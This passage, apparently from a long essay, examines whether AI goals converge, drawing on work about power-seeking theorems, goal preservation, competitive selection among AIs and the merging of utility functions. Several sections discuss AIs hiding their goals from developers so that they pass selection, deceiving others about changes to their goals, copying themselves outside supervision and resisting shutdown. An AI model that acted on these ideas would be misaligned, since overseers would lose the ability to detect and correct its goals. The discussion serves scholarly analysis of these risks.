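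He also proposes adding a sealed region called Dreamland, with a great many harmless states in which the agent does things like count sheep. If states are counted as the theorem counts them, agents would tend to prefer Dreamland to either room, and designers could easily keep them out of trouble. If that seems absurd because an intelligent agent would see that the dream states are all much alike, then counting states is a poor guide to its behaviour.

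*What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) discusses an earlier model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares that divides the universe into regions. An agent that is indifferent to what happens in a region prefers to drain its resources if it can use them better elsewhere. The paperclip maximizer would treat the stamp factory this way. But Thorstad objects that such theorems assume little about designers, and that many of them concern agents with little moral understanding or motivation. The theorems don't establish whether developers will build agents like that.

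How these disputes turn out matters less for terminal convergence than the fact that Gallow, Tarsney and Thorstad all take an agent's final goals as given and discuss what it will do. Even if a thousand of Tarsney's random agents all chose the more powerful position, their utility functions would still be as different as when he drew them.

### Whether a means can become an end

Something like this has happened to people. Animals that ate well, mated and rose in status tended to leave more offspring, but hardly any could plan to have offspring. Natural selection produced animals that wanted food, sex and status for their own sake, and humans inherited those wants. One participant in the LessWrong thread observed that most of our instinctive final values began as means to reproduction.

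Curiosity has a similar history. A pure paperclip maximizer would learn a fact only if it expected the fact to help it make more paperclips, but people enjoy learning about galaxies they will never visit. Arbital suggests that humans have this separate drive because our ancestors learned by reinforcement for a long time before they evolved the ability to choose actions for their consequences.

Something similar might happen to a trained AI. Thorstad describes an agent that other researchers trained to open chests with keys. It acquired the goal of collecting keys as well as the goal of opening chests, and where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. Opening a chest required a key, so rewarding the agent for opening chests also strengthened its habit of picking up keys, whether or not it needed more.

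Thorstad doubts that much more capable systems would make this mistake, since training in a wide range of environments makes such errors rarer. He asked the language model GPT-4o about collecting only keys, and it correctly explained why this would be foolish. But a model can describe a mistake when asked and still have acquired odd goals of its own. Broad training also helps only where pursuing the means often fails to serve the end. Keys are useless in most environments, so varied training would soon weaken a general tendency to value them, but more computing time is useful in nearly all environments, so varied training might do little to stop a system from valuing it for its own sake.

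The opposing argument is that an agent that already has a final goal doesn't need to value its means for their own sake. As Arbital points out, people fly without any special love of buying plane tickets. A strong chess program usually protects its pawns but will sacrifice one to reach checkmate. A program that valued pawns for their own sake would sometimes keep the pawn and lose the game.

Suppose the paperclip maximizer has stored 100 units of energy, each enough to make 1,000 paperclips, and is considering whether to start valuing stored energy for its own sake. If it came to value each unit as much as 2,000 paperclips, it would never spend any, and would make 100,000 fewer paperclips. It judges the change by its current goal, as Häggström's paperclip maximizer does when it considers ecosystems, so it refuses. Omohundro describes one exception, in which a defeated machine may accept altered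 goals because the alternative is destruction.

These two arguments are compatible because they concern different stages. The argument from evolution and training is about how goals form. At that stage, something other than the agent's own final goal determines which changes happen. For our ancestors it was reproduction, and for a system in training it is the reward. Such a system may not yet have a settled goal or any way to resist. The argument from goal preservation is about how an agent keeps a goal once it has one, can foresee what a change would do, and has some control over whether the change happens. Both arguments can apply to the same machine. Training might give it a love of keys, and it might then protect that love against anyone who tried to remove it, even if it understood where the love came from.

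The boundary between the stages isn't sharp. A system might be capable enough to protect its goals while developers are still training it. Or it might finish training as confused about its goals as Häggström thinks people are, in which case a means it pursued every day could gradually become an end.

### One set of ends or many

Even if means do become ends, they may not become the same ends in every mind. The agent in the chest game came to value keys because its training involved keys. Thorstad mentions another agent that was trained to harvest trees where they were plentiful. It learned to chop as fast as possible and went on to cause deforestation elsewhere. Neither agent would have acquired the other's habit. Evolution has produced the same pattern. Nearly all animals have to eat, but cows want grass and vultures want carrion.

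A few means, including energy, information and staying intact, are useful almost everywhere, so minds with very different histories might all come to value them. They still wouldn't necessarily share a utility function. Training usually rewards a system's own success in getting energy or staying intact, so the resulting goals may well be agent-relative, like those of the two AIs that each wanted the last server. The minds might also weigh the shared ends differently. If one values a day's energy as much as ten new facts and another values it as much as a thousand, they will disagree about whether to spend that energy on a telescope that would discover a hundred facts. Each mind could also keep its other goals, so that one valued energy and paperclips while another valued energy and stamps.

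Turning means into ends would give many minds the same intricate values only if they had been through much the same history. The means that are useful in nearly every environment are few and general, so minds that valued only those could share a goal, but it would be fairly simple. Human values are intricate because many of them, such as a taste for ripe fruit or a fondness for faces that look like infants', came from particular circumstances. A mind with a different past could also have intricate values, but it would have no reason to acquire the same details.

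## What competition selects for, and why commerce is a special case

Suppose a thousand AIs have a thousand different final goals and never change them. If the AIs with one kind of goal grow faster than the others, they will eventually control almost everything. Competition could therefore make the goals of powerful AIs more alike, even if no AI ever learned or reconsidered anything.

In 1970, the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin listed three conditions for natural selection, which Boudry and Friederich apply to AI in *The Selfish Machine?*. Individuals must differ (variation), their offspring or copies must resemble them (inheritance), and some variants must survive and multiply more than others because of their differences (unequal growth). The conditions don't require genes or living things, and a process can meet some of them but not others. Empires, for example, grow at different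 rates without having offspring, and most computer viruses spread at different rates but never mutate.

Competition can change what AIs want only if the AIs want different things, their copies inherit those wants, and the wants affect how fast the AIs grow. The last condition is the hardest to meet. If the paperclip maximizer and the stamp maximizer run their factories equally well and reinvest equally, neither gains on the other.

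Selection also can only favor variants that already exist. In *Market Competition and Selection* (2007), the economists Blume and Easley quote Armen Alchian's comparison of business to a race, which the fastest runner wins "even if all the competitors loaf". Likewise, a population of AIs could settle on a goal that was only better than the others present at the start, and a population that started with different goals could settle on a different one.

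### Five settings

How much an AI's goals affect its growth depends on who or what decides which AIs multiply.

| Setting | What selection favours | Are final goals exposed to it? |
|---|---|---|
| AI products sold in a market | Whatever buyers will pay for and the law permits | Only where a goal changes behaviour that buyers notice |
| Models that a developer keeps or discards | High test scores and other traits the developer wants | Often, because the developer can reject a model for what it seems to want, but a model that hides its goal may pass |
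| Military rivalry | Effectiveness against the enemy and obedience to one's own side | Loyalty is exposed, and other goals are exposed if they affect fighting |
| Replicators without a market | Fast, reliable copying and staying in existence | Heavily, unless the replicators plan far ahead |
| One self-modifying system without rivals | Nothing, because there is no population | No, because the system judges any change to its goals by the goals it already has |

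In markets, laboratories and armies, people decide which systems get copied. Boudry and Friederich call this domestication, because biologists usually define domesticated animals as those whose reproduction humans control. For example, GPT-5 exists because people at OpenAI chose to build it, not because GPT-4 outcompeted other language models in the wild.

The traits that domestication produces depend on what the breeders select for. Many dogs are meek and obedient because people killed the aggressive ones or kept them from breeding, but people also bred some fighting dogs to be vicious. An army that kept only its most lethal AIs would have domesticated them in this sense, and they could still be very dangerous. The army would presumably also discard any AI that turned on its own side. If two armies both selected for loyalty, their AIs would be loyal to different sides.

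Space probes that build more probes from the material they find, and AI programs that copy themselves onto unguarded machines, can multiply without a market, whether or not anyone wants the copies. In the 1960s, the biologist Sol Spiegelman put RNA from a virus into a test tube with the enzyme that copies it, and repeatedly moved some of the copies to a fresh tube. Short strands copy faster, so the strands became shorter over time and lost genes that the virus had needed to infect bacteria.

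A self-modifying system without rivals may change a great deal, but it chooses the changes itself. Boudry and Friederich see no reason to think this selection would be blinder than selection by human breeders.

A market is unusual because buyers do much of the selecting. Boudry and Friederich point out that flying became much safer in a competitive industry, partly because passengers cared about safety. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 revealed serious security failures, and the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. If passengers had cared only about ticket prices, the same competition might have made flying more dangerous. Sellers also copy one another's ideas, so their products can become similar even if no product drives another off the market.

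Even in a market, competition may not select the firms that are best at pursuing profit. Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, describe a model by Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner in which owners take dividends out of their firms. A firm that maximizes the expected value of its dividends keeps only a limited reserve, so a run of losses will almost certainly bankrupt it eventually. Firms that follow some other policies may survive forever, so after a long time nearly all the surviving firms will be ones that did not maximize profits.

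### Drives without rivals

In his dialogue with Muehlhauser, Goertzel objected that Omohundro's argument for universal drives rests on evolutionary ideas. He thought the argument might hold for a population of distinct AIs competing for resources, but that it seemed to fail in other cases, such as a "mindplex", his word for a mind made up of other minds.

A commenter replied that the drives follow from having goals at all. An AI can expect to keep pursuing whatever it wants, and its later attempts will go better if it is smarter, so it has a reason to improve itself even if no other AI exists. Competition would remove AIs that lacked the drives, but there will be no such AIs if every AI that can reason about its goals already has the drives or adopts them.

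The reply is right about how Omohundro's argument works, since his chess robot would have a reason to protect itself even if it were the only robot in the world. But the reply assumes an AI that plans for its own future. Another commenter pointed out that users can adjust the strength of a chess program, and that an AI won't care about becoming more intelligent unless someone makes it care. Goertzel's objection is stronger for systems like that. Unless a designer wanted such systems to have the drives, the drives would become common only if systems that happened to have them crowded out the rest.

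This limits what we can learn from commerce. If every AI on sale were polite, cautious and eager to help, buyers' tastes would probably explain it, and we would learn very little about a probe that copies itself or an AI that runs an army.

The absence of a market doesn't refute the general claim of convergence either, because it removes only one possible cause. If one government owned the only advanced AI and sold nothing, the AI's successors might still reason their way to the same moral truth, or escaped copies might compete for computers until only one kind was left.

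### The case that selection drives goals together

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom described how selection might make minds alike. He imagined a future in which minds run as software and can easily copy themselves. Some spend part of their resources on things like play, art and friendship, while others spend everything on earning more and making more copies. If these activities bring no competitive advantage, the minds that pursue them become a shrinking share of the population. The result could be a rich and complex economy containing nobody whose welfare matters. Bostrom argued that, under some conditions, only globally coordinated control of evolution could prevent this.

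*Technology will destroy human nature* (2012) makes a similar argument using Spiegelman's RNA. As technology removes constraints on our bodies and minds, people will be tempted to get rid of whatever those constraints made necessary. Anyone who refuses may lose out to those who don't, just as the original RNA strands lost out to shorter ones.

The economist Robin Hanson predicts in *On Evolved Values* that "we will mainly value reproduction". He thinks we could avoid this only by stopping evolution or slowing it drastically. This would take a strong government over the whole civilization, and would work only until that civilization met expanding aliens. He also thinks a civilization that stopped changing would risk slowly rotting.

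Dan Hendrycks argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, since there are many AIs, they differ in fitness, and developers keep and copy some of their features more than others. Competition between companies and between countries pushes people to hand over more decisions and to adopt the most effective agents. Hendrycks expects those agents to be deceptive and power-seeking, with weak moral constraints. Software also copies itself much faster than animals breed, so AIs could go through many generations in a short time.

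If these arguments are right, competition would make goals more alike by making them simpler. Spiegelman's RNA lost detail as it adapted, and the minds Bostrom describes lose their art and friendships. Roughly one short goal remains, which is to make more copies of oneself. Since that goal is agent-relative, two lineages that shared it would still have different utility functions.

### Breeders and escaped copies

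Boudry and Friederich think Hendrycks's argument uses "natural selection" in two different senses. AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but so does dog breeding. The prediction that AIs will become selfish comes from evolution in the wild, where nobody chooses which animals breed, and those that protect themselves and gather resources usually leave more offspring. If developers reject systems that seem selfish or deceitful, selfishness is a disadvantage.

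Developers can't see exactly what they are selecting, because nobody can simply read a large neural network's goals from its weights. Boudry and Friederich reply that farmers bred plants and animals long before anyone knew about DNA. Breeding sometimes went wrong, as when some potato varieties turned out poisonous, but the farmers were still selecting for what they wanted.

The comparison with farming is less reassuring if an AI can understand its breeders. It might work out which goals developers would reject and hide them. Boudry and Friederich accept that a selfish AI would do this, but point out that the AI would already have to be selfish. For natural selection to produce that selfishness, AIs would have to become slightly more selfish over many generations without their designers ever effectively selecting against it.

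That is a good reply to Hendrycks, but as they acknowledge, it leaves another danger. An AI could acquire an odd goal by accident in training, as the agent in the chest game learned to seek keys, and start hiding it once it was clever enough. Hidden goals would also make convergence less likely. Developers can't select against goals they can't detect, so AIs that hid their goals successfully could keep very different ones.

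Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about AIs that "go feral", meaning that they copy themselves without human supervision and compete for computing time and money. They quote the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who imagines an army that walls off ten thousand square miles and lets millions of robots fight for control of a factory, where the winners can print their offspring. After many generations, machines like these might seek dominance and aggressively resist anyone who tried to switch them off.

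But even escaped AIs might not evolve blindly. If they understood their situation, they could plan their own evolution and make mutations very rare. Plant and animal cells generally make at most about one error for every ten billion base pairs of DNA they copy, and that still leaves enough variation for evolution. Software can be copied far more accurately by comparing several copies and correcting any differences. Without new variants, competition can only change the proportions of the goals that were there at the start.

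### Patient agents with different ends

Christiano (2013), in *Why might the future be good?*, doubts that evolution favours self-interest. Suppose one agent wants a universe full of happy people and another wants a universe full of copies of itself. If the first started making people happy right away, the second would expand unchecked. So the first does better to gather resources just as quickly and use them later, unless the two can agree to stop racing. While they compete, both agents do the same things, so competition doesn't favour either of them.

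What competition does favour is patience. Suppose two AIs start with equal wealth and earn 10% a year on whatever they don't spend. At the start of each year, one spends 1% of its wealth on its final goal and the other spends 4%. The first AI's wealth is multiplied by 0.99 × 1.10 = 1.089 each year, and the second's by 0.96 × 1.10 = 1.056. After a century, the ratio between them is

(1.089 / 1.056)<sup>100</sup> ≈ 21.7.

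The AI that spends 1% is now about 22 times as rich as its rival. It gave up little to get there, because after about 45 years it was four times as rich, and from then on it spent more on its goal each year than the rival did.

Now suppose both AIs spend 1% a year, one on paperclips and the other on stamps. Both multiply their wealth by 1.089 each year, so if they start with half the wealth each, they will still have half each after a century or a million years. Their utility functions will be as different as they were at the start.

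Natural selection has clearly shaped what animals want, but Christiano gives two reasons why AIs could be different. Animals rarely plan for distant outcomes, so selection could work only through what they wanted directly. People are better at planning, but they can't pass on their values reliably. A charity has the same difficulty, because new staff gradually pull its values back towards those of the people it can recruit. An AI that planned far ahead and copied its goals exactly would have neither problem.

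Competition would favor patient AIs, and because patience is part of a utility function, their utility functions would become alike in this one respect. An AI that mainly wanted something for itself this year would lose out to one that cared about the next thousand years. Christiano expects preferences about one's own near future to die out for this reason, and is optimistic about the preferences that would remain. *Should we expect the future to be good* disputes this optimism and doubts that people with our values will have a disproportionate influence on the future. The doubt is reasonable, since a patient AI that wants stamps grows as fast as one that wants people to be happy.

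### Which traders survive

Blume and Easley (2006) prove a related result about markets in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* They show that, under certain conditions, which traders survive in the long run depends only on how patient they are and how accurate their beliefs are.

Blume and Easley (2006), in *The Market Organism*, work through a simpler version. In each period, one of several states occurs at random, such as rain or sunshine. Markets are complete, which here means that for each state, traders can buy a security that pays out only if that state occurs. The traders live forever and all consume one good, whose total supply stays within fixed limits. They can differ in three ways:

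- A trader's payoff function gives the value to her of consuming any particular amount of the good.
- Her discount factor, β, is a number between 0 and 1. The value of consumption is multiplied by β for every period she has to wait for it, so a patient trader has a β close to 1.
- Her beliefs assign a probability to each state.

Her survival index is

s = ln β − Σ p ln(p/q),

where p is the true probability of a state, q is the probability she assigns to it, and the sum covers all the states. The sum is zero if her beliefs are correct and positive if they aren't. If any other trader has a higher index, she vanishes, meaning that her consumption almost certainly shrinks towards zero. The payoff function doesn't appear in the index at all, as long as it meets some standard conditions. One is that consumption becomes extremely valuable to a trader who has almost none.

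Suppose rain and sunshine are equally likely. Anna knows this and has a discount factor of 0.96, so her index is ln 0.96, or about −0.041. Ben has a discount factor of 0.99 but thinks the chance of rain is 60%. His index is about −0.010 − 0.020 = −0.030, which is higher than Anna's, so she vanishes even though she is right about the weather. If Ben instead thought the chance of rain was 70%, his index would be about −0.097, and he would vanish.

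If Anna and Ben have logarithmic payoff functions, each spends a fraction 1 − β of their wealth in every period, so Anna spends 4% and Ben spends 1%, like the two AIs in the growth example. They divide the rest between the securities according to the probabilities they assign. Ben puts too much on rain, so his wealth grows relative to Anna's when it rains and usually shrinks relative to hers when it doesn't. Over many periods, this error loses him more than it gains him, but if he overestimates the chance of rain only slightly, his higher saving more than makes up for the loss.

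All the traders in the theorem want the same good, so it doesn't directly compare traders who want paperclips with traders who want stamps. But what traders do with the good once they have it doesn't affect how they fare in the market. If the good is grain, one trader could eat hers and another could burn his as an offering, and neither would have an advantage if they were equally patient and well informed.

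The theorem also doesn't support the claim that competition produces expected-utility maximizers, because Blume and Easley assume from the start that the traders are maximizers. In earlier work comparing rules for saving and investing, they found that some rational rules lose to rules that no rational trader would follow.

Which traders survive also depends on market conditions. Blume and Easley explain that optimists can win when markets are incomplete, meaning that traders can't insure against every risk. The optimists may push an asset's price so high that better-informed traders sensibly save less and consume more now, and these traders then disappear from the market because they saved too little.

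Kogan, Ross and colleagues find that markets eliminate traders with worse forecasts if either the total supply of goods or the traders' aversion to risk, measured over proportional gains and losses, is bounded, but that the result can't be extended much beyond these cases. *Market selection in large economies* (2019) finds that in an economy with a very large number of small traders, survival also depends on the curvature of preferences, or how quickly extra consumption loses its value.

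A growing AI economy might not satisfy the original theorem's conditions. Competition could then favour a certain attitude to risk as well as patience and accurate beliefs. But two AIs could have the same attitude to risk and still want different things.

### When there is nothing to spare

The AIs in the growth example could afford to spend 1% of their wealth a year on their final goals. A rival that spent nothing would be 2.7 times as rich as either of them after a century, and more than 20,000 times as rich after a thousand years.

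If an AI earns only enough to maintain itself, spending on anything else is eventually fatal. Suppose it needs its entire 10% return for electricity, repairs and defence. If it also spends 1% of its wealth each year on paperclips, it will have 37% of its wealth left after a century and about 0.004% after a thousand years. A rival that spends nothing extra keeps all of its wealth and can take over what the first AI gives up. The first AI will fail sooner if it can't defend itself below a certain size.

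A far-sighted AI can respond by making no paperclips for now, keeping pace with the rival, and storing its plans until the competition eases. Shulman argued that storing them could be an extremely small disadvantage. He imagined two civilizations that send out probes to colonize the universe. One wants to create happy people, and the other only wants to spread. The probes need huge amounts of technical and navigational data in any case, so instructions to create happy people later might take up only a billionth more storage. Since data is a small part of a probe's mass, these instructions might slow it by only a trillionth. By the time the other civilization's probes had travelled ten billion light-years, the slower probes would be a hundredth of a light-year behind. Differences in the distances between stars would matter far more.

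If the race went on forever, even this handicap would be decisive. Shulman's argument depends on the expansion of the universe, which carries galaxies away so fast that probes can reach only those within a few billion light-years. Once the civilizations have claimed everything in reach, the one that wants happy people can start creating them. A critic objected that this civilization might still have to spend everything on defence. Shulman replied that interstellar distances are large, and that a civilization under threat could at least use its resources quickly, before anyone took them.

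If the competition never eased, the AI that wanted paperclips would never make any. It might even delete its goal to save storage, as Bostrom's point about rarely used parts of a utility function suggests. In a permanent struggle for subsistence, minds with different goals could therefore end up with only the goal of growing.

A temporary struggle would still eliminate some goals, because not all goals can be postponed. An AI that wants to keep a particular forest alive has to look after it now. When resources barely cover survival, it would lose to an AI that would be satisfied with planting a forest in a billion years. Much of what people value, such as friendship, music and bringing up children, also requires ongoing time and resources, so minds with human values would be at a disadvantage. The paperclip maximizer and the stamp maximizer could both postpone their goals, and if they survived,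 they would still want different things.

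## Minds that change or merge their goals to deal with one another

A paperclip maximizer normally has reason to keep its goal. But if it depends on others who would treat it better if it wanted something else, changing its goal may be the best way to get more paperclips. Omohundro noted this exception in connection with threats. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, develop it into an argument about how the goals of powerful AIs might become alike. (An AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is an AI that can handle roughly the full range of tasks that humans can.)

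### Promises and threats that others can believe

Miller and colleagues describe a two-period game between an AI and a woman called Alice. Alice moves first and can play Nice or Mean. The AI moves second, and would like to promise her a reward for playing Nice. Suppose the AI is the paperclip maximizer, that Nice would bring it 100 extra paperclips, and that the reward would use up 30. If Alice believed the promise and the AI kept it, the AI would end up with 70 more paperclips. But once she has played Nice, rewarding her would only lose the AI 30 paperclips, so it won't do it. Alice foresees this and plays Mean.

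Now suppose the AI adds a term to its utility function that makes breaking a promise as bad as losing 40 paperclips, and lets Alice see the new function. It would then rather give up 30 paperclips than break its word. Alice knows this, plays Nice and gets her reward, and the AI gains its 70 paperclips.

Threats work in the same way. Alice has no reason to fear punishment for playing Mean, because the damage would already be done and punishing her would leave the AI with fewer paperclips. If the AI visibly comes to value revenge, she does have reason to fear it, and if she then plays Nice, the AI never has to give up paperclips to punish her.

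It may seem that the AI could keep its old goal and simply act as the new one would require. But Alice responds to what she can see of its goals, and she knows that an unchanged AI would break its word when the time came. Changing the utility function is itself one of the actions that lead to more paperclips. Miller and colleagues give three conditions for an AI to want such a change:

1. It expects to be better off after the change, as measured by its old utility function.
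2. It cares how other agents will treat it.
3. Other agents can observe its utility function, at least in part.

Condition 1 is enough to make the change rational, but they expect it to hold mostly when conditions 2 and 3 do.

Some useful goal changes would be strange. Suppose two agents must agree on how to split $100, and get nothing if they fail. An agent that visibly hates receiving less than $80 will probably get $80. If both agents have changed themselves this way, both get nothing. A paperclip maximizer that expects to meet enemies could make itself detest green paperclips. Enemies who wanted to hurt it would then make green paperclips, which still count as paperclips under its original goal. An AI with different enemies would do better with a different aversion, so such changes could easily make minds less alike.

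### One dominant AI, a few peers, or a crowd of equals

How much an AI changes itself depends on the other agents around it, and Miller and colleagues consider three environments. An AI that is by far the most powerful agent doesn't need anyone's trust and will probably keep its goal. An AI with a few powerful peers will probably make some changes, and a more intelligent one may make different changes because it understands game theory better. Among many equals, where the slightest weakness is fatal, AIs may give up nearly everything they originally wanted. This is the only one of the three environments in which Miller and colleagues think AIs might end up with almost the same utility function.

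For this reason they distinguish two versions of the orthogonality thesis. Under the strong version, more or less any level of intelligence is compatible with more or less any final goal in *every* environment. Under the weak version, each such combination is compatible with *some* environment. They deny only the strong version, which leaves Bostrom's claim about which minds are possible intact. A highly intelligent mind that cares only about paperclips could last if it dominated its environment, but among powerful peers it would have reason to change that goal.

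Their model makes four assumptions. Many AIs compete for resources they need to survive, an AI slightly less competitive than its neighbours dies, all of them have the same technology, and they don't coordinate to limit the competition. Every day, each AI meets another at random. Both could gain by cooperating, but an AI's only reliable way to signal that it will cooperate is through its utility function. Let p be the share of an AI's utility function devoted to influencing others, which leaves 1 − p for its other goals, such as making paperclips. If a higher p always brings in more resources, an AI with a p of 0.6 loses to one with 0.7, which loses to one with 0.8, until p is close to 1 in all the survivors. A paperclip maximizer that would die out if its goals were fixed can survive this competition by rewriting its own utility function.

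Miller and colleagues call this convergence "merely a possibility" and give reasons it might fail. One function might work best near a black hole and another in the space between galaxies, although a single larger function could contain instructions for both. The best function might also depend on which functions neighbouring AIs have. Suppose two AIs compete for a prize worth 10. An aggressive AI takes the whole prize from a passive one, two passive AIs get 5 each, and two aggressive AIs fight and lose 5 each. When all the others behave the same way, an AI does better by doing the opposite. With these numbers, the population settles at half aggressive and half passive.

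Visible honesty isn't always an advantage either. In another of their examples, an AI defends a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak, and only the AI knows which. An attacker will leave a strong castle alone, destroy a weak one, and raid the surrounding fields if it can't tell. An AI that can't lie will say when its castle is strong, so its silence reveals weakness, and it loses the castle half the time. If everyone knows the AI might lie, the attacker can't tell and always raids the fields. If an untouched castle is worth 10, a raided one 8 and a destroyed one 0, the honest AI averages 5 and the one that might lie gets 8.

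The assumption that the AIs don't coordinate causes a deeper difficulty. If they came to share a goal, they could cooperate more easily and agree on a limit to p that let each keep more of what it originally wanted. If each mainly wanted its own survival, cooperation would stay hard and the pressure would continue. The pressure is therefore most durable when the common goal is agent-relative in this way, but then the AIs don't have the same utility function.

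The original goals would not disappear completely either. A paperclip maximizer has reason to accept only changes that lead to more paperclips, so Miller and colleagues expect it to keep some weight on paperclips. Two AIs might be identical except that one keeps 1% of its weight on paperclips and the other keeps 1% on stamps. Whenever two options were equally good for influencing others, the two AIs would choose differently because of that 1%.

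### Whether the change has to be real

All this depends on others being able to see an AI's goals. It could show them its code, or a community of AIs could agree on a program that inspects each member and reports only its utility function. An AI's actions also reveal something about its goals. But an AI built as a large neural network might first have to rebuild itself in a form that others could check. Miller and colleagues suggest that many AIs might converge on types of utility function that are easy to verify. Presumably these would often be simple, which makes convergence on a complicated one less likely.

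An AI would serve its old goal even better by convincing others that it had changed when it hadn't. It could also change sincerely but hide a virus near its code that would later restore the old goal. The changed AI wouldn't want to change back, so it would have to spend resources searching itself for traps its earlier self might have set. Its partners would worry about the same traps and trust it less. Miller and colleagues accept that this makes changing less worthwhile.

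An AI that expects many future dealings can also earn trust without changing its goals, by keeping its promises to protect its reputation. Miller and colleagues answer that one betrayal may be worth more than a good reputation, and that an AI that can rewrite itself loses less by betraying someone, because it can win back trust by visibly changing again. This answer assumes that others can reliably check the AI's new utility function. If they can't, reputation matters more and changing goals achieves less.

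The AI could also use a contract instead of changing its goals. It could give Alice's reward to a third party, with instructions to hand it over if she plays Nice. Alice would then not need to trust the AI, which could still want only paperclips. But the third party would have to be strong enough to resist the AI, and the most powerful AIs might not find one that is.

Even a sincere change may be small. If the paperclip maximizer and the stamp maximizer both adopted the term about promises, they would be trustworthy but would still want different things.

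### Merging goals

Two AIs can go further and adopt each other's goals. Suppose a paperclip maximizer and a stamp maximizer share two regions of space. Region X can yield 10 paperclips or 2 stamps, and region Y can yield 2 paperclips or 10 stamps. If they divide each region in half, the paperclip maximizer makes 5 + 1 = 6 paperclips and the stamp maximizer makes 1 + 5 = 6 stamps. If both adopt the goal of maximizing paperclips plus stamps, they will use all of X for paperclips and all of Y for stamps, and make 10 of each, which is better by both AIs' original standards.

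The two AIs could get the same result by trading. The paperclip maximizer gives up its half of Y for the other half of X, and each AI keeps its own utility function. If someone can enforce the contract, merging adds nothing here. Without enforcement, each AI might fear that the other would later try to retake the region it gave up. An AI that values paperclips and stamps equally has no reason to retake either region.

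The sum of two utility functions isn't an arbitrary choice of compromise. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, gave conditions under which a group's utility function has to be a weighted sum of its members' functions. The members' preferences and the group's preferences must all satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, and whenever every member likes one lottery at least as much as another, so must the group. (His proof contained an error, but others have since published correct ones.)

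The argument for the theorem is roughly as follows. If each member's expected utility is the same under two lotteries, the group must be indifferent between them, so the group's ranking depends only on the members' expected utilities. Tossing a fair coin to choose between two lotteries gives each member the average of their expected utilities from the two. The axioms imply that the same is true of the group's expected utility. A function of the members' utilities that preserves averages must be a weighted sum, apart from an added constant that doesn't affect any choice.

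### Where the weights come from

The theorem does not specify the weights, and even allows one member to have all the weight. If a paperclip counts w times as much as a stamp, the merged AI in the two-region example will use X for paperclips and Y for stamps whenever w is between 1/5 and 5. But if it discovers a third region that can yield 4 paperclips or 6 stamps, it will make the stamps with w = 1 and the paperclips with w = 2, since 4 × 2 is more than 6.

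Giving everyone equal weight doesn't determine what the merged AI will make, because utilities have no common unit. The stamp maximizer could assign 10 to each stamp instead of 1 without changing its preferences. In an unweighted sum, the 2 stamps from region X would then count for 20 and the 10 paperclips for 10, so the merged AI would make stamps everywhere. Mononen notes in *Observable Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* that critics of Harsanyi's result object that the weights have no meaning of their own, because nobody can separate them from the scales of the utility functions.

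One way to choose is the Nash bargaining solution from bargaining theory. The parties choose the outcome that gives the largest product of their gains, where a party's gain is how much more it gets than it would without a deal. If one AI would otherwise make 6 paperclips and the other 6 stamps from their halves of the regions, the solution is 10 paperclips and 10 stamps, a gain of 4 for each AI.

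Now suppose the paperclip maximizer could instead seize both regions in a war that reduced its total by one paperclip, leaving 11 paperclips and no stamps. The solution becomes 11.5 paperclips and 2.5 stamps, with all of X and three quarters of Y used for paperclips. A weighted sum ranks this outcome as highly as any other only if a paperclip counts exactly five times as much as a stamp. The two AIs have the same goals as before, but the compromise function has changed because their power has changed.

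### When the parties disagree about the facts

Harsanyi's theorem also assumes that the parties agree about probabilities. If they don't, a fixed weighted sum can leave both worse off than necessary. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) shows this with a robot that will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90% sure the robot will see a red cake, and Bob is 90% sure it will see a green one.

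If the robot halves the cake, each of them gets 20. They could instead tell the robot to give the whole cake to Alice if it looks red and to Bob if it looks green. Each would then expect 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this arrangement, which is in effect a bet on the colour.

A robot that maximizes a fixed weighted sum after seeing the cake can't carry out the bet. Whatever the cake's colour, the robot gives it all to Alice if her weight is more than two thirds, gives it all to Bob if her weight is less than one third, and cuts it in half if her weight is in between. At exactly one third or two thirds, the robot is indifferent between two options, but no way of breaking the tie gives both people 27.

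Critch proves what has to replace the fixed sum if the machine's policy is to be Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy would be better for one party without being worse for the other. At each step, the machine must choose the action that maximizes

w<sub>1</sub>P<sub>1</sub>E<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub>P<sub>2</sub>E<sub>2</sub>.

Here w is a party's starting weight, P is the probability the party's beliefs gave to everything the machine has observed so far, and E is the party's expected utility from the action, according to its own beliefs. Weight therefore shifts towards whichever party predicted the observations better. If Alice and Bob start with 0.5 each and the cake looks red, her weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and his becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. She now has nine tenths of the total, so the robot gives her the cake.

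The shift can change what a merged mind pursues. Suppose the paperclip maximizer and the stamp maximizer start with equal weights, and then a series of events occurs. The first maximizer had given each event a probability of 60%, and the second had given each 50%. Each event multiplies the weight of paperclips relative to stamps by 1.2. After nine events, this relative weight exceeds 5, and the machine starts making paperclips in region Y too. An exact copy of the machine that observed different events in another galaxy might end up making only stamps.

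We can still describe both copies as maximizing one function, but only if we imagine a hidden coin toss that decides whose beliefs are true and whose goal is correct. Critch suggests that for a human who acted roughly this way, shifting towards one of the goals might feel like finding the answer to a moral question.

Critch assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and still disagree, but such disagreement may be rare among AIs that can share their evidence. If they have the same beliefs, their weights never shift, and Harsanyi's fixed sum is correct. The result also doesn't ensure that both parties would accept a deal or negotiate it honestly. A policy that serves only Alice is Pareto optimal, and either party might gain by exaggerating what it could get without a deal.

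Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, add that the parties must be willing to uphold the contract after its implicit bets are settled. Bob may want to back out when he sees a red cake and he has lost the bet. Two AIs that merged completely would avoid this problem, because the losing AI would no longer exist separately to back out.

### Counterparts who never meet

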